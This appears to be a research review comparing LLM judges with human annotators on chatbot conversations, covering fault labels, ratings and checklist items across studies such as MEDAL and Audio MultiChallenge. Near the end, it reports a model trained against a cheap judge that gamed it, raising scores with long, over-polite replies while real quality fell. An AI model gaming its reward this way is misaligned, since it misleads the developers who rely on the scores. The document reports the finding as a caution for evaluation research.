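In one French test conversation, a user has spilled coffee on a keyboard and asks how to clean it without breaking anything. The chatbot suggests removing the coffee with a spatula or a bread knife. Researchers can have people and an LLM judge evaluate this conversation in three ways. A rating is a score from 1 to 5 for how good the chatbot was overall. A fault label records whether a particular fault, such as a lack of common sense, is present. A checklist item is a question specific to this conversation, such as whether the chatbot told the user to unplug the keyboard. The person who annotated the conversation gave it a 3 and marked a lack of common sense.

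A rater choosing a score has to decide which qualities count and how much. People and LLM judges should therefore agree more often on a checklist item that only requires looking for one piece of advice. Most recent studies fit this expectation, but they also differ in their conversations, judges and measures of agreement.

### Why accuracy misleads when faults are rare

Suppose people find a lack of empathy in 5 of 100 conversations. Judge A never reports the fault. Judge B reports it in 8 conversations, including 4 of the 5. Each judge agrees with people on 95 conversations, so both are 95% accurate, although A is useless for finding the fault.

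Precision is the share of the judge's reports that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's faults that the judge reports. F1 combines the two. With TP for faults that both report, FP for the judge's false alarms, FN for the faults it misses and TN for conversations that both call free of the fault:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 for "fault present" = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

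F1 for "fault absent" = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1, fault present | 0 | 0.62 |
| F1, fault absent | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only the figures for "fault present" separate the two judges. But F1 also depends on how common the fault is. If 50 of the 100 conversations lacked empathy, and judge B had the same recall and false alarm rate, its F1 for "fault present" would be 0.87. A judge tested on conversations chosen for their faults will therefore usually have a lower F1 on ordinary conversations.

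### From ABC-Eval to MEDAL

Human annotators labelled faults before LLMs did. In 2023, Sarah Finch, James Finch and Jinho Choi published ABC-Eval, a method in which trained annotators mark specific chatbot behaviours, such as self-contradiction, instead of rating the chatbot. Few crowdworkers passed the training. Later that year, Sarah Finch, Ellie Paek and Choi tested whether ChatGPT could find nine such behaviours in real conversations between people and chatbots. ChatGPT had trouble judging coherence and common sense.

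In *Soda-Eval* (2024), GPT-4 labelled faults in a large number of replies from the SODA dialogues, and people checked a small portion of the labels. This costs much less than having people label every reply, but it makes GPT-4's labels the standard for most of the data.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) used an LLM to find conversations that probably contain faults and people to supply the final labels. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B played the users. Each received a scene, a persona and a mood, and talked to eight open chatbots in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese or Spanish. The models wrote directly in each language, which avoids the problems of translated test sets.

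This produced 38,400 dialogues. GPT-4.1 removed those in which the simulated user had swapped roles or mixed languages, and labelled the remaining 35,927. In every language, it gave the top score to at least 70% of the dialogues, so a random sample would have contained few faults. Mendonça and colleagues instead chose 100 dialogues per language, balanced across the faults GPT-4.1 had found, the overall scores and the chatbots.

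Ten annotators with training in linguistics then labelled the 600 dialogues. They gave each chatbot an overall score from 1 to 5 and marked whether it was ever uninterpretable, unsafe, repetitive, incoherent, irrelevant or factually wrong, or lacked empathy or common sense. They counted a chatbot as lacking empathy if it failed to show appropriate emotional understanding when the context called for it.

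### Overall scores in MEDAL

The judges received the annotators' guidelines. These are the Spearman correlations between the judges' overall scores and the annotators':

| Judges compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.453 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off and medium | 0.458 | 0.452 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.411 | 0.464 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.356 | 0.420 |
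| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 0.282 | 0.404 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking | 0.421 | 0.397 |

o3 has the highest correlation, 0.475, with a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.54. The order of the leading judges is uncertain. If the scores of o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning correlate with each other at 0.7, the Williams test gives a t of only 0.8 for the difference between the two judges' correlations, which is not statistically significant.

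Mendonça and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts, except for OpenAI's models. Qwen is also an exception on overall scores. Reasoning may not be the cause of the gains, because most rows compare separately trained models. Only the GPT-5 row compares one model at two settings, and there reasoning made almost no difference.

Noise in the human scores partly explains the low correlations. In the four languages with two annotators, α for the overall score ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. If the average, about 0.38, is the reliability of one annotator, the highest correlation a judge could reach is about 0.74 with the mean of two annotators and 0.61 with a single one. The best judges are still well below both figures.

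### Missing empathy and common sense

Every judge's F1 for "fault absent" was comparable to the annotators', but this is easy to achieve because most faults are rare. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 for "fault present" on missing empathy and missing common sense. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that these faults are often not obvious from the wording. In a Chinese dialogue, a woman who has just got her driving licence wants to celebrate, and the chatbot recommends bars and cocktails. A person marked this as unsafe and lacking common sense because the chatbot never mentions drink-driving, and gave it a 2. GPT-4.1 found no fault and gave it a 5.

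Mendonça and colleagues describe the annotators' own F1 as strong on every fault, but their agreement figures suggest otherwise. On missing empathy in French, for example, the two annotators agreed on 97 of 100 dialogues, yet α was only 0.39. Only one plausible set of counts fits both figures: both annotators marked one dialogue, and just one annotator marked each of three others. That gives an F1 of 0.40.

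The same calculation works for the other languages with two annotators. The next table shows the total counts for all 400 dialogues. It leaves out "uninterpretable" because the English annotators agreed perfectly on it and the counts can't be recovered.

| Fault | Marked by both | Marked by only one | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factually wrong | 48 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Unsafe | 18 | 18 | 0.67 |
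| Incoherent | 60 | 81 | 0.60 |
| Lacks common sense | 11 | 18 | 0.55 |
| Lacks empathy | 14 | 28 | 0.50 |
| Irrelevant | 33 | 70 | 0.49 |
| Repetitive | 28 | 68 | 0.45 |

A judge that agreed with the annotators as well as they agree with each other would reach only about 0.50 on missing empathy and 0.55 on common sense. The best judges score below 0.4, so they fall short of that level, but by less than their scores alone suggest. The comparison is rough because the judges' figures cover all six languages and the annotators' cover only four.

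Mendonça and colleagues report that judges came close to human performance on factual errors and repetition. That is a good result for factual errors, but for repetition it mostly reflects how little the annotators agreed with each other, as the table shows.

Accuracy would not have shown any of this. The annotators agreed on whether empathy was missing in 93% of the 400 dialogues, but a program that never reported missing empathy would also have matched an annotator's label 93% of the time.

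### How GPT-4.1 affected the test

GPT-4.1 helped choose the dialogues and was also one of the judges. A test set built mainly from dialogues it has flagged leaves out most of the incoherent dialogues it misses, so it will find a larger share of the incoherent dialogues in that set than it would in general. GPT-4.1 had the highest recall of all the judges, and Mendonça and colleagues cite that result in defence of using it alone to label the dialogues, but the selection could have produced it.

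The paper acknowledges that the test set contains too many of the faults GPT-4.1 can detect. If those faults are easier to detect, the other judges' recall on ordinary conversations may be lower than the test suggests.

German and Spanish had only one annotator each, so the results in each language depend on one person's standards, and agreement between annotators can't be checked. The chatbots were small and medium-sized open models, mostly from 2024. The simulated users rarely complained, whereas a real user's complaint, such as "that's not what I asked," would help a judge find the fault.

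### Checklist items written for one conversation

Checklists produce the highest agreement. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) tested voice assistants on 452 recorded conversations with 47 speakers. In one, a speaker orders four yuccas, then changes the number to six. The people who recorded each conversation wrote yes-or-no items about what the assistant's last reply should do, such as avoid mentioning leather products. They wrote 1,712 items in all.

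Human graders and six LLM judges applied the items to replies from two assistants. Kappa between a judge and the human graders ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4-mini. For o4-mini, the F1 scores for items met and items not met averaged 0.937.

Agreement on single items doesn't carry over fully to whole conversations. An assistant passes a conversation only if its reply meets every item, and each conversation has nearly four items. Gosai and colleagues report 93% agreement on items, so if errors were independent, the judge would match the human graders on every item in only about three out of four conversations. The pass rate would be affected less, because an error changes the result only when the reply meets all the other items.

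The item writers also had to exclude general requirements for a good conversation, so a rude reply could pass. A longer reply can meet more items simply because it contains more, and assistants with longer replies scored higher. Partly for this reason, Gosai and colleagues included items about things to avoid. When they read the replies of the highest-scoring assistants, they found no evidence that length explained the scores. Another drawback is that someone has to write new items for every new conversation.

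### Other yes-or-no questions

A judge can be asked the same narrow question about many conversations. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested AI agents that look things up for a simulated user. For example, the user might ask when the big game is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Lakers basketball game in October. The open model GPT-OSS judged whether the agent had fully met each request. It also scored whole dialogues on five aspects, such as relevance and efficiency, using five-point scales.

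Gholami and colleagues report a kappa between the LLM judge and human annotators of 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for the quality aspects. This is the most direct evidence that agreement depends on the question the judge is asked, because the judge and the kind of conversation were the same. The true difference may be larger, since the 0.53 uses quadratic weights, which give partial credit for near misses. Both figures are reported without a sample size, so their precision is unclear.

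The nine agents also rank differently on the two questions, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall quality score but the second-worst rate of task success, 56.3%. It made few, tidy searches and wrote fluent answers that often didn't give users what they had asked for.

The newest judges in these studies are Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of speech models play roles, such as a doctor and a patient, in one-minute conversations. LLM judges and five human experts answered yes, partly or no to whether a model had kept to its role. With "partly" counted as "yes", Opus 5 matched the experts' majority verdict on 125 of 140 performances (89.3%) and Sonnet 5 on 119 (85.0%).

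The models kept to their roles in roughly 60% of cases, so the high agreement can't be explained by one answer being rare. If Opus 5 and the experts each answered yes that often, 89.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Agreement was lower on the three-way answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74, in part because the experts answered "partly" much less often than Opus 5 did.

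Pairs of experts agreed 77% to 88% of the time, so Kim and colleagues conclude that Opus 5 is as consistent with the human consensus as the experts are with one another. That comparison favours the judge, because a majority vote of five is less noisy than one expert's answer.

### Ratings on four different samples

Studies that asked for ratings found anything from weak to very strong agreement. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and three people rate emotionally difficult conversations from 1 to 10. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge of lines written to continue everyday conversations. The table also includes two studies from earlier sections.

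| Study | Judge | Items | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiTalk* | Gemma 4 31B | 100, from five speech models | 0.85 to 0.89 by group of aspects; 0.90 for the final score |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70 dialogues, from five chatbots | 0.65 empathy, 0.54 respectful tone, 0.38 engagement, 0.34 ethical guidance |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 lines | 0.34 intentionality, 0.35 style; above 0.5 for two other aspects |
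| Zhang and Traum | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 20 contexts, three replies each | 0.29 to 0.54, depending on the rater and the judge |

The wide range of quality in the sample probably explains much of *MultiTalk*'s lead. Its five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13 points out of 100, while people scored 69. Some of the models could barely take part in Chinese. The result also depends on the judge. With the other judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreement fell to 0.73 on the aspects tied to a speaker's role in the meeting.

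Zhang and Traum found that LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Their two human raters, one of them an author, had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, and the four correlations between a person and an LLM averaged 0.43. Zhang and Traum call the agreement between people and LLMs close, but it is close only relative to how well the people agreed. The correlations are low partly because Zhang and Traum calculated them separately for each source of replies, so they don't reflect the judges' ability to tell that the human replies were better.

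Gandhi and colleagues' low correlations are imprecise, since with 50 items a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.56. The two aspects with higher correlations measured how closely a line matched the one a person had written, much like the content ratings in UPHELD. Judging that match is easier than judging what the speaker intended, but it doesn't measure quality.

It was also a poor guide for training. Gandhi and colleagues used those two aspects to train a small model to continue conversations as a person would. Claude was too expensive to use as the judge. They chose Qwen2.5-3B instead because its scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's. This was weak evidence that Qwen agreed with people. If Claude's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with both human ratings and Qwen's scores, the correlation between Qwen's scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5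 to 1.

During training, Qwen's scores rose steadily while the model's lines got worse. The model learned to write long, over-polite replies and to offer several alternatives in brackets. These habits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. In blind comparisons on 100 conversations, people preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time, but they never preferred a line from the models trained with the judge.

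### Separating the question from the sample

The studies' headline numbers can't be compared directly because kappa, F1 and correlation are different measures, but some can be roughly converted. MEDAL's annotators reported missing empathy in 7% of dialogues. If a judge reports it equally often, an F1 of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. That is far below the 0.68 to 0.87 for task success and checklist items, even though all three are yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no format is therefore not enough to produce high agreement. Whether the answer can be checked against something definite, such as a number the user gave, seems to matter more.

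How well judges agree with people about empathy can depend on the chatbots sampled and the question asked. A lack of empathy was among the hardest faults for MEDAL's judges to find, yet of the four aspects that Deng and colleagues tested, empathy had the highest correlation between judge and human ratings. Their chatbots' average empathy scores ranged from 4.2 to 7.4 out of 10, so a judge could do well by ranking them roughly. MEDAL's judges had to decide whether a particular chatbot had fallen below an acceptable level, and few chatbots had. A developer could reasonably use a judge to compare the empathy of two very different chatbots, but not to find individual conversations that lacked empathy.

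Judges have improved more on some questions than on others. On the checklist items, GPT-5 mini had a kappa of 0.870, compared with 0.811 for the older GPT-4.1. On MEDAL's overall scores, GPT-5 without reasoning was only 0.005 ahead of GPT-4.1. Opus 5's result on role-playing is encouraging, but none of these studies tested it or any other 2026 model on MEDAL's dialogues, so it is unknown whether current judges miss a lack of empathy as often as older ones did.
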